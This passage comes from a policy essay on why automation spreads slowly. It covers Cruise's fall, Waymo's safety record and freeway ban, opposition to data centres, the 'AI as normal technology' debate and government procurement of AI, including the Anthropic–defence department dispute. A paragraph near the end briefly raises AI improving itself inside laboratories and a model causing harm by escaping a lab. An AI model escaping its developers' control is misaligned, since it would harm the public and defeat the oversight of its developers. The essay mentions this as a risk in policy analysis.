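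The two agencies can also approve the same service area at different times. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the commission approved Waymo to serve the rest of the San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California. The DMV had approved the same areas the year before.

### The fall of Cruise

In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

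On the night of 2 October a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that, the day after the crash, Cruise had shown officials video only up to the car's first stop, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. The CPUC accused Cruise of misleading it by omission for 15 days. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists all three of Cruise's permits as suspended.

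Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report in January 2024 found that employees had meant to show regulators the full video but had poor internet connections, and that they had not mentioned the dragging to the officials. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to government. During 2024 Cruise paid $112,500 to settle the commission's case and $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. It also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

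By then Cruise had recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software, its chief executive had resigned, and it had laid off about a quarter of its staff. It resumed driving in other states with safety drivers. On 10 December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. GM cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition.

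The dragging was a serious engineering error, but one that further development could fix, and Cruise had a software fix within about six weeks. Cruise's technology may have been weak in a broader way. In 2023 the company confirmed that its cars needed help from remote staff about every four or five miles. Waymo's Californian cars stopped for remote help about once every 200 miles in the third quarter of 2026. The two companies may count such help differently, and the figures are three years apart, but the gap is large.

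The suspension had an institutional cause, since regulators acted partly because they could no longer trust what Cruise told them. But the permit system did not stop robotaxis in San Francisco. Waymo kept its permits and grew under the same agencies. GM's withdrawal came more than a year later and looks mainly economic. GM could have kept funding Cruise but judged that the business would not justify the expense.

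Cruise also depended on a single parent company's budget, much as Cabinentaxi had depended on a single ministry's. No other developer was close to putting PRT in a city when the German government cut Cabinentaxi's funding, but Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in several cities when GM cut Cruise's.

### How safe Waymo's cars are

Waymo's driverless fleet numbered 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). It served 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

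Waymo's main published safety comparison, a 2025 journal article by its own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a driver. They took Waymo's crashes from reports required by NHTSA. For human drivers, they used police records and traffic estimates from the same areas, gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, and adjusted for unreported minor injury crashes. Comparing crashes per mile at each level of severity, they found that Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians.

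Comparing Waymo with the average human driver favours Waymo, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly answers this objection. It found 92 percent fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than against people driving recent models with modern safety aids. Waymo helped to write both studies, although outsiders can check the crash reports behind the first. Neither provides much evidence about motorways, where Waymo had hardly begun to carry the public.

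Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Americans suffer about 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower, a company with no deaths at all would have to drive far enough for human drivers to cause about three:

miles needed = 3 ÷ (1.25 ÷ 100 million) = 240 million

At its current Californian rate, Waymo needs almost two years to drive that far in the state, and longer if anyone dies.

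The CPUC counts any contact, however slight, as a collision. According to Hubbard, Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. No benchmark for human drivers covers contacts this minor, so the rate is useful mainly for tracking Waymo's own progress.

None of these measures captures the behaviour that led California to restrict Waymo that autumn. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in California as an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Nobody was hurt and no car hit anything at the construction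 site, so a comparison of crash rates would have missed that incident.

KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* adds that after similar incidents in May, Waymo stayed off freeways for more than two months and recalled nearly 4,000 cars, but the problem came back. The ban will last until the company shows the DMV that it has fixed the fault.

The DMV did not restrict Waymo's service on ordinary streets. Its April 2026 rules let it limit a company's fleet, area, speed or weather conditions without suspending the whole permit. This makes it easier to justify acting early, because officials who can only shut a company down have a reason to wait until something terrible happens. After the DMV acted, Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets.

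Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls later that month, one over closed lanes and one over officers directing traffic by hand. NHTSA was also asking why Waymo's cars still passed stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it. These faults all involve temporary signals that people give to other people, which a guideway doesn't have. The state has now begun to write a machine-readable substitute. Local emergency officials can send companies an electronic order to clear an area, and the cars must start leaving within two minutes. Robotaxi companies, which at first avoided a common standard for roads, now have to meet one for emergencies.

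### Rivals in the United States and China

Amazon's Zoox runs cars without steering wheels or pedals in San Francisco and Las Vegas. Nuro is allowed to deploy in two counties south of San Francisco. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, under Texas's lighter rules, but in California it is allowed to test only with a safety driver. No American competitor has given nearly as many driverless rides as Waymo.

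The larger competitors are in China. Baidu won permission in 2022 to charge for rides with nobody at the wheel in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing, and by autumn 2025 it reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week, a little over half as many as Waymo. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in several Chinese cities. City governments there choose the zones and issue the permits, and some actively promote the industry. Wuhan taxi drivers complained in 2024 that Baidu's cheap fares were taking their income, but the service kept growing.

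Pony.ai and WeRide may also test in California. They are unlikely to go beyond testing, because a federal rule from January 2025 bars Chinese driving software from new cars, starting with the 2027 model year.

### Places that say no

New York law requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing robotaxis in the state outside New York City, then withdrew the plan in February 2026 (IT之家, *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望*, 2026, citing TechCrunch). Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, credits the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions with keeping the company out of the city. Taxi drivers have a lot to lose, since many went into debt to buy the medallions needed to run a yellow cab.

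Waymo has kept lobbying in New York. Together, Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million on lobbying New York officials in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). An Uber-backed group that wanted changes to car insurance spent $12.7 million of that, so most of the money had little to do with robotaxis. In September a Waymo-backed campaign for driverless cars began work, with a former head of the state's motor vehicle department on its roster (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

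After Waymo mapped Boston's streets in 2025, city councillors responded by proposing an ordinance that would have required a human safety operator in every car and a study of the effects on jobs before any service began. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck and delivery drivers, backed it and has campaigned for human operators in other states, much as New York's transit union defended the second worker on subway trains.

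In California, the Teamsters concentrated on trucks and nearly won a ban on heavy driverless ones. The legislature passed the bill in 2023, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Mishra, 2026). The DMV's new rules allow such trucks after 500,000 test miles in each phase.

These places differ largely in who has the power to refuse robotaxis. Texas barred its cities from regulating driverless cars in 2017. Californian cities also have little say, and *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that San Diego transport officials asked for more say after the freeway ban. Where state law requires a driver, as in New York, opponents only have to prevent a change in the law.

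Liability has been less of an obstacle than it was for automated highways. A robotaxi company usually owns the car, controls the software and carries the passenger, so an injured person knows whom to sue. Traffic fines were harder, because police had no driver to ticket. In California, officers send a notice to the company instead, and the DMV can consider those notices when it reviews the company's permit.

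Companies would prefer one national rule. Federal law already stops states from setting their own standards for a car's design where a federal standard exists, while states license drivers and write traffic rules. Driving software is part of the car and also does the driver's job, so both levels of government can claim authority over it. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating how automated cars perform. The Senate's version stalled the next year, partly over whether injured passengers would keep the right to sue, and later attempts have met the same opponents. A car without a steering wheel, like Zoox's, also needs an exemption from federal standards that assume one, and the law caps ordinary exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer.

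### What the change of form gave up

PRT's designers also had access to existing streets, but they lacked the sensors and software to run automated vehicles on them. Robotaxis therefore show that changing a system's form can remove an institutional obstacle once the technology permits it, but not that UMTA could have had robotaxis in 1975 with better rules.

By using streets, the companies gave up the "rapid" in personal rapid transit. Their cars sit in the same traffic as everyone else and add to it. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 percent of Waymo's Californian miles had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Raytheon had assumed 40 percent for PRT 2000. On Hubbard's figures, the average passenger travelled 4.25 miles, but the fleet drove about 8.2 miles for each ride:

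33.3 million miles ÷ 4.08 million rides ≈ 8.2 miles

Someone making the same trip in their own car would add a little over half as much traffic. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were exploring new areas, so the share could fall again.

The economic question is also still open. Public officials refused PRT partly because they would have to defend the losses. Investors bear the losses from robotaxis, and can accept them for years before they stop funding the service, as GM did. A city that lets its bus service shrink because robotaxis are available would have no control over whether investors stop.

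Popular Science suggests that streets could become true guideways once robotaxis fill them almost entirely. Someone would first have to exclude other cars. Many state and local officials doubted they could dedicate lanes in this way for the automated highway, and a DMV permit would not settle the question.

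## What the transit record predicts about AI adoption

Most of the stalled programmes needed at least one thing that robotaxi companies did not, such as a public buyer, a track or an agreed design. Five conditions recur in the transit cases where automation stalled even though somebody had a working prototype or could probably have built one.

1. A public body has to buy one large unit that it cannot try in small pieces. A city that built a tenth of a PRT network would have learned little about the rest.
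2. The system needs its own site or route, such as a guideway or an automated motorway lane.
3. Many owners have to adopt the same interface before any of them benefits, as with European train control.
4. Staff or neighbours can refuse it. New York's subway workers have this power through their contract, and residents in Lille used it to get rid of a viaduct.
5. The benefit arrives after the sponsor has left office. The Secretary of Transportation tried to get round this at Morgantown by moving the opening to before an election.

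A project that meets one of these conditions will not necessarily fail. Line 14 of the Paris metro met the first two and opened anyway, because the trains it relieved were already full. A project can also stall on a single condition. European train control mainly met the third, and 35 years after work began it covered a tenth of the main network. The list fits the transit cases partly because it is based on them. AI is a fairer test because the list is not based on AI cases.

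### Scoring five uses

In the table, 0 means that a condition is absent, 1 that it partly applies and 2 that it fully applies. The scores are judgements, and adding them up treats all five conditions as equally important, which they probably are not.

| Use of AI | Large public purchase | Own site or route | Shared interface | Staff or neighbours can refuse | Benefit after sponsor's term | Total |
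|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coding agent in a firm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Building data centres | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Clinical AI in a national health service | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Control of a grid or air traffic | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Anyone with a phone can start or stop using a personal AI assistant at any time, so these assistants should spread as fast as people find uses for them.

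A coding agent is a program that writes, tests and changes software with little supervision. A firm can buy one for a single team, use it on existing code and cancel after a month. It scores 1 because programmers can ignore it. Firms will probably adopt it quickly, and any delay will probably come from having to check its output and reorganise work within the firm.

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, are as large and indivisible as any guideway, but private companies pay for them. Each one needs land and a great deal of electricity, and its neighbours can object. The officials who approve one hear the complaints during construction, while much of the tax revenue comes later. But a data centre's users do not have to live nearby, so if one town refuses, the developer can try another. Towns are therefore likely to refuse many data centres, but total construction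 is likely to slow much less than the number of refusals suggests.

Clinical AI, such as software that reads scans, is harder to spread. Each hospital can buy it separately, so the purchase is only partly indivisible. But the software has to exchange data with many hospitals' record systems, and doctors, who are responsible for their patients, can decline to rely on it. It will probably succeed in many trials at single hospitals but spread slowly to others, much like the prototypes UMTA funded in the 1970s.

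Automating control of an electricity grid or a country's air traffic meets nearly every condition. The operator has to replace a system that can never stop, every neighbouring grid or airline has to work with the replacement, controllers can refuse, and the work will outlast several ministers. AI will probably spend years advising human controllers before it takes over from them. Full control will probably come first where an operator is building something new and has no existing staff, as it did with driverless metros.

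### Businesses and their employees

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that the share had reached a quarter by December 2026, a rise of about seven points in a year. At that rate, half of American businesses would be using AI by mid-2030, though new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate.

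Census Bureau figures from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones. The bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Comparing the latest share with the 9 percent of firms that planned to use AI at the start of 2025 therefore overstates growth.

Firms have become good at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares what firms expected with what they did six months later. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. Managers who can forecast their use that closely are probably following ordinary plans and budgets, and nothing has yet forced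 them to move much faster.

A count of firms understates how far AI has spread, because most firms are small and large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special Census questionnaire, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used it. A large private firm meets few of the five conditions. It needs no outside body's consent, and it can spread the cost of learning over many employees. Most of this use is still narrow, and 57 percent of the firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

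Employees can use AI without waiting for a decision from management. In August 2026, Gallup found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 16 percent daily. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that in Gallup's February survey of 23,717 employees, half used AI but only 41 percent said their organisation had integrated it.

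The two sets of surveys allow a rough estimate of unofficial use. In the last quarter of 2025, 46 percent of employees told Gallup that they used AI. Even if everyone at the firms in the Census figures used it, that would account for only 32 percent:

46 − 32 = 14 percent of workers using AI where the employer reported none

The true figure could be lower, because Gallup counts people who use AI only a few times a year and includes government employees, whom the Census survey leaves out. In February only 28 percent used AI a few times a week or more, and all of these frequent users could work at firms that had adopted it. So there is a good deal of unofficial use, but much of it may be occasional.

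In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 percent said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. These are respondents' own impressions, and people are not good judges of how much time a tool saves them.

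Still, the gap between individuals and organisations is plausible. An accountant who finishes a report an hour early adds nothing to profit unless the firm sells more work or employs fewer accountants. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* concludes that the benefits appear mostly in individual tasks and much less in how whole workplaces run. Competition may also hide some of the gain, because when all firms become more efficient, they tend to pass the savings on to customers.

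The prediction for coding agents was less accurate. IDM reports that only 10 percent of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents in software engineering, compared with 12 percent in IT and 3 percent in manufacturing. Manufacturing's low rate makes sense because agents there have to work with machinery. But 10 percent is low for software engineering if firms need nobody's permission to use coding agents. Some respondents' firms write little software, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since June. Even so, most of the delay must come from inside firms, where staff refusal is the only one of the five conditions that matters much.

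### The tutor that pupils ignored

A school district can license an AI tutor for a few classrooms without any other district joining in, so a tutor also meets hardly any of the conditions. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in one Tennessee district. They randomly assigned students to use Khan Academy, an online learning service, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during remedial maths sessions that the schools already held every day. The tutor coached students without giving away answers.

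*One Click Away* estimates the gain at 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a median student up two or three percentiles nationally. A full year of active participation would be worth about 0.14 standard deviations. These gains are similar to those from Khan Academy without the AI, so the tutor seems to have added little. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, had already told Chalkbeat that the tutor was a "non-event" for most students. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that it was ready for a keen student who wanted a tutor, but that most students did not use it that way.

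The trial shows that a system can pass every institutional obstacle and still go largely unused. The schools made the tutor available but did not achieve adoption, meaning regular use. Detroit's people mover had the same problem. The trial does not show that AI tutoring fails, because it tested only one tutor, built to wait for questions, on students who were behind in maths and had little reason to ask any.

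A second trial shows how much the work around a tool can matter. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, all with access to Khan Academy. Better-organised support led students to use it more and learn more. The researchers attribute the usual poor results of such software to the schools' circumstances. Teachers have to solve technical problems, reorganise lessons and find time in a crowded timetable, without knowing whether the software will help.

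For AI, the list therefore needs a sixth condition, that people have to change their routines to benefit. This mattered less in transit, where a passenger only had to board. The condition applies to coding agents and much office work, and it would help explain why so many employees report gains that their employers cannot find in the accounts.

### Neighbours against data centres

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Q1 2026* (2026) from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the firm 10a Labs. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the tracker's second-quarter figures as 45 projects worth $68 billion. These totals combine blocked and delayed projects, and Data Center Watch sells detailed reports on the subject, so it benefits when the opposition looks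 important.

A narrower count from the data provider Relae supports this. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that community opposition stopped 16 data center projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The 16 projects would have cost an estimated $64 billion in total.

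The clearest evidence comes from the elections of 3 November 2026, when Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections, counted 41 local measures on data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters took the more restrictive side in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five complete bans and 12 partial ones, and defeated 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments. These places are not typical, because measures usually reach the ballot where the subject is already controversial, but such a lopsided result is still striking. Voters in six earlier contests that year also took the restrictive side.

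Neighbours do not always succeed in blocking a project. Fortune (2026) reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and that construction began a few weeks later. The outcome depends on who has the legal power to refuse, as it did with robotaxis in California and New York. A zoning ban stops a project, but a developer can go ahead after a vote that only expresses an opinion.

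The prediction that developers would simply move to other towns is holding up less well over time, because the towns have begun to act first. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists places that passed temporary bans before anyone had proposed a data centre there:

- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months while officials write land-use and environmental rules.
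- Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month ban after developers had approached neighbouring communities.
- Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centres until 2031, citing its limited water supply.

Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year ban on data centres after Google proposed a $2 billion one across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. When one town refuses a data centre, other towns become more likely to receive a proposal, so they have a reason to refuse in advance. This is nearly the opposite of the first-buyer problem, in which each buyer has a reason to wait for another to go first.

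States can close off far more sites than a town can. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide bans on data centres early in 2026, and Maine's failed by one vote in the state House. In July, New York became the first state to block new large data centres, for up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered a pause on new connections to the grid and an audit of projects. Abbott is a Republican and New York's governor is a Democrat, so a change of government is unlikely to end the opposition.

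The opposition has not stopped the industry from growing. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* reports that the five largest cloud companies were on course to invest more than $650 billion in 2026. *Our latest work*, a list of studies by the AI research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the first half of the year were worth $198 billion, about three-fifths of what the cloud companies invest in six months. That ratio overstates the opposition's strength because a project's value covers several years of spending and some of the delayed projects will go ahead, although the $650 billion also includes chips and buildings in other countries. The opposition is large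 enough to change where companies build and what they pay, but so far the figures do not show that it has changed how much AI they can run.

### Do organisations set the pace?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI's effects would arrive slowly for the kinds of reasons that held up the transit programmes. They separate four stages, in which researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and then organisations and habits change enough for the benefits to spread. Better models speed up the first two stages, but the last two depend on how fast people can change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those to go slowest in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

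Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology to reject the idea that it is something like a separate species that will escape the usual limits. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean that AI will be unimportant. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan said that the pace of adoption depends on how quickly human behaviour can change and organisations can work out new business models.

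*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also corrects some supporters who thought that a disappointing new model proved the argument right. The argument does not depend on AI improving slowly, so the quality of a new model is little evidence either way. Fast adoption in hospitals, courts or control rooms would count against it. The guide also compares this view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon outstrips people at everything, and explains why a middle position between the two is hard to find.

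Their more recent position gives more weight to reform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation called STABL and describe advanced AI as transformative. They still hold that human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than the models' abilities do, but they criticise people who stop there. In medicine, for example, clinical trials do take years however quickly AI finds new drugs, and they think the next step is to ask how to make trials faster.

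Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, makes the same point from the perspective of medical policy. She compares medicine with housing, which remains expensive for political reasons even though builders have long known how to build it better. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians that people are adopting generative AI in the most ordinary way imaginable.

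The transit programmes only partly support this view. Cities did leave working technology on the test track, but nearly all the cases involve public bodies and heavy construction, and most AI products involve neither. Critics have focused on that difference and have at least three replies.

AI spreads without procurement. According to Gallup, employees were ahead of their organisations in adopting it in February. However, an employee using a chatbot unofficially can write a memo faster but cannot change how the company approves memos. McKinsey's flat profit figures suggest that most of the money is in changing processes like approval.

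AI also gets cheaper very fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. That 750-fold fall is much larger than the roughly 47-fold fall that 13-fold a year would give over 18 months, so the speed varies a great deal from one test to another. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that run from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

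How much this matters depends on how much of the bill is for AI. Suppose a hospital spends 100 on introducing an AI system: 10 on computing, 40 on software to connect it to patient records, and 50 on training staff and checking results. A 13-fold fall in the price of computing changes the total very little:

0.8 + 40 + 50 = 90.8

For a personal assistant, which needs no connecting software and no training, the same fall in price removes nearly the whole cost. Cheaper AI therefore speeds up adoption much more for uses that were already easy than for hard ones.

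The third reply is that AI can do part of the adapting itself. If it wrote the connecting software for a tenth of the price, the hospital's bill would fall much further:

0.8 + 4 + 50 = 54.8

This is a better argument than the one from price because it rests on reducing costs that organisations have always had to bear. The remaining 50 depends on how much of the training and checking people insist on doing themselves.

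theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, a blogger, takes the argument to its limit. In that essay the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can learn to do everything a person can, including managing other AIs, and nobody has given a good reason why it cannot. Companies can record people doing a job and use the recordings for training. If that is correct, the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are only jobs that AI has not yet learned.

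Kapoor and colleagues answer that AI has improved quickly on tasks where success is easy to verify, and that its performance on these tasks is pulling further ahead of its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They intend to repeat the test with newer models. The result matters for claims about AI automating science, but it is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about adapting. It is easy to verify whether a hospital's record system exchanges data correctly with a new program, so by their own account this is the kind of task at which AI improves fastest.

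The dispute over capability also overlooks whether new organisations can replace established ones. Where they can, automation can spread without the established ones adapting. Robotaxi companies did not need to persuade transit agencies to automate, because they could start their own service. Similarly, a new accounting or software firm built around AI can take customers from older firms without waiting for them to change. But a new organisation cannot simply replace a national health service or an air traffic authority, because the law gives them the job. Even AI that could do everything a person can would need these bodies' agreement or a change in the law.

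Some people at AI companies expect AI to overcome political obstacles too. Teslo recounts that an employee of an AI laboratory told her future AI would be persuasive enough to do so, and that models already beat professional debaters on some tests. The data centre votes give some reason for doubt. Voters went against data centres 40 times out of 41, even though companies with a large interest in those contests have access to the best models. This is a weak test, however, because nobody has shown that developers used AI to campaign.

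*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection. It accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption in dangerous fields is slow, but argues that AI is still not normal because it may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. The disagreement is partly about the word "normal", but the essay fairly warns against treating low adoption figures as evidence that the eventual effects will be small.

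### Whether slow adoption buys time

If organisations take years to hand work over to AI, safety researchers and regulators might use those years to find and fix the AI's faults. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time". The scores suggest the delay is longest in some of the places where errors would do most harm. An AI that controls a power grid, for example, could black out a country, and it meets four of the five conditions in full.

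Delay matches danger partly by luck, since none of the conditions measures danger. A bank can give a coding agent access to its payment systems without asking anyone outside the bank. A town that refuses a data centre affects a model that helps with homework and one that helps design weapons equally. Delay also holds back uses that would save lives, as it did with American train control. Kapoor and colleagues give resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

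The conditions offer almost no protection outside formal deployment. People who use a personal assistant at home need nobody's consent, and neither does someone who uses AI to commit fraud or break into a computer system. Slow adoption can also help attackers. A hospital that takes three years to approve AI tools for defending its network may face criminals who adopted the same tools in a week. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become better at withstanding harm rather than rely on keeping models from people who would misuse them.

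Laboratories are also largely exempt from the five conditions. Only the need for sites and the power of neighbours affect them, by making computing scarcer and more expensive. A company that trains a model can use it for its own research the same day, because it is already the owner, the buyer and the employer, and the work has no outside interface. If AI does begin to improve itself, as *AI 2027* imagines, it will start where the score is close to zero. Narayanan answers that even then the effects on the rest of society would have to pass through slow organisations. That is reasonable for economic effects, but it does not cover a model that causes harm from inside the laboratory or by escaping from it.

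Delay is also useful only if somebody uses the time to work, which UMTA's grants office failed to do. It can end suddenly, as it did on American railways after the Chatsworth crash, and a crisis could push governments into adopting AI just as quickly.

Officials who temporarily ban data centres are unusual in having a plan for the time they gain. Data Center Watch reports that they are using it to write rules on land, noise, water, electricity and who pays for new power lines. These rules address residents' complaints, not what the AI models the data centres run can do.

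## Purchasing, permits and liability as levers over AI

National governments can influence AI models more directly than towns can by refusing data centres. They can set conditions when they buy AI, promise to buy safety technology that nobody wants to be the first to try, block dangerous models, and make companies pay for harm.

### What US agencies must ask for

A government can put a safety requirement into a contract without passing a law. UMTA had great power to do this because most American cities depended on its grants.

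In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI, M-25-21 on how agencies use it and M-25-22 on how they buy it. The White House (2025) said they would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", but they kept many of the safeguards. The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains that agencies must test "high-impact" systems before using them, assess their effects and keep monitoring them. High-impact systems are those whose output largely decides something that affects people's rights or safety.

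The purchasing memorandum gives agencies ways to enforce this. They must write contracts that let them test a product before the award and monitor it afterwards, according to Centre Law Group's *Current OMB Requirements for Federal AI Use and Procurement*. The contracts must also specify who owns the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) adds that agencies should prefer American products and make sure different systems can work together.

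Suppliers know roughly what evidence a federal buyer wants, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive the safeguards for high-impact systems. The purchasing rules also exempt national security, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes, and the government's most dangerous uses of AI are likely to be in that area.

OMB added a third memorandum, M-26-04, in December 2025 to carry out an executive order against "woke AI". It requires agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Officials can use the same contracts to demand safety testing and to pursue the president's politics.

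### When a government is a big enough customer

Whether a government's terms reach other customers depends on what it costs the supplier to make a separate version. Suppose an AI company earns 100 a year, and a government requirement adds 2 percent to the cost of every sale it covers. A separate government version costs 0.5 a year to maintain. If the government accounts for 1 of the 100, the company compares two costs:

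one version for everyone = 2% × 100 = 2

separate government version = (2% × 1) + 0.5 = 0.52

The company makes the separate version, so the requirement does not affect other customers. One version for everyone would be cheaper only if the government accounted for more than 75 of the 100.

The US government is nowhere near that. In July 2025 the defence department gave Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of at most $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.25 percent of what the company spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. As the example predicts, Anthropic also supplied national security agencies with a separate version called Claude Gov.

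Some requirements are hard to confine to one version of a model. A company cannot easily protect its weights from theft for one customer and leave them exposed for the rest, and most serious tests examine the model that all the versions come from. If a laboratory wants the contract enough, a small customer can therefore influence its security and testing more than it can influence how the products behave day to day. Anthropic, for example, went through 18 months of vetting to get clearance for secret work.

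### The defence department and Anthropic

In early 2026 the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used its buying power to remove safety limits. The best account is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a federal ruling from the Northern District of California based largely on undisputed facts.

Claude Gov had looser rules than the public product and allowed work such as offensive cyber operations. Anthropic forbade only a few uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the department used the model or enforce the limits by technical means.

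In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing, because it thought Claude was not safe enough for either. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Congress created the supply chain label in 2010 to exclude suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems.

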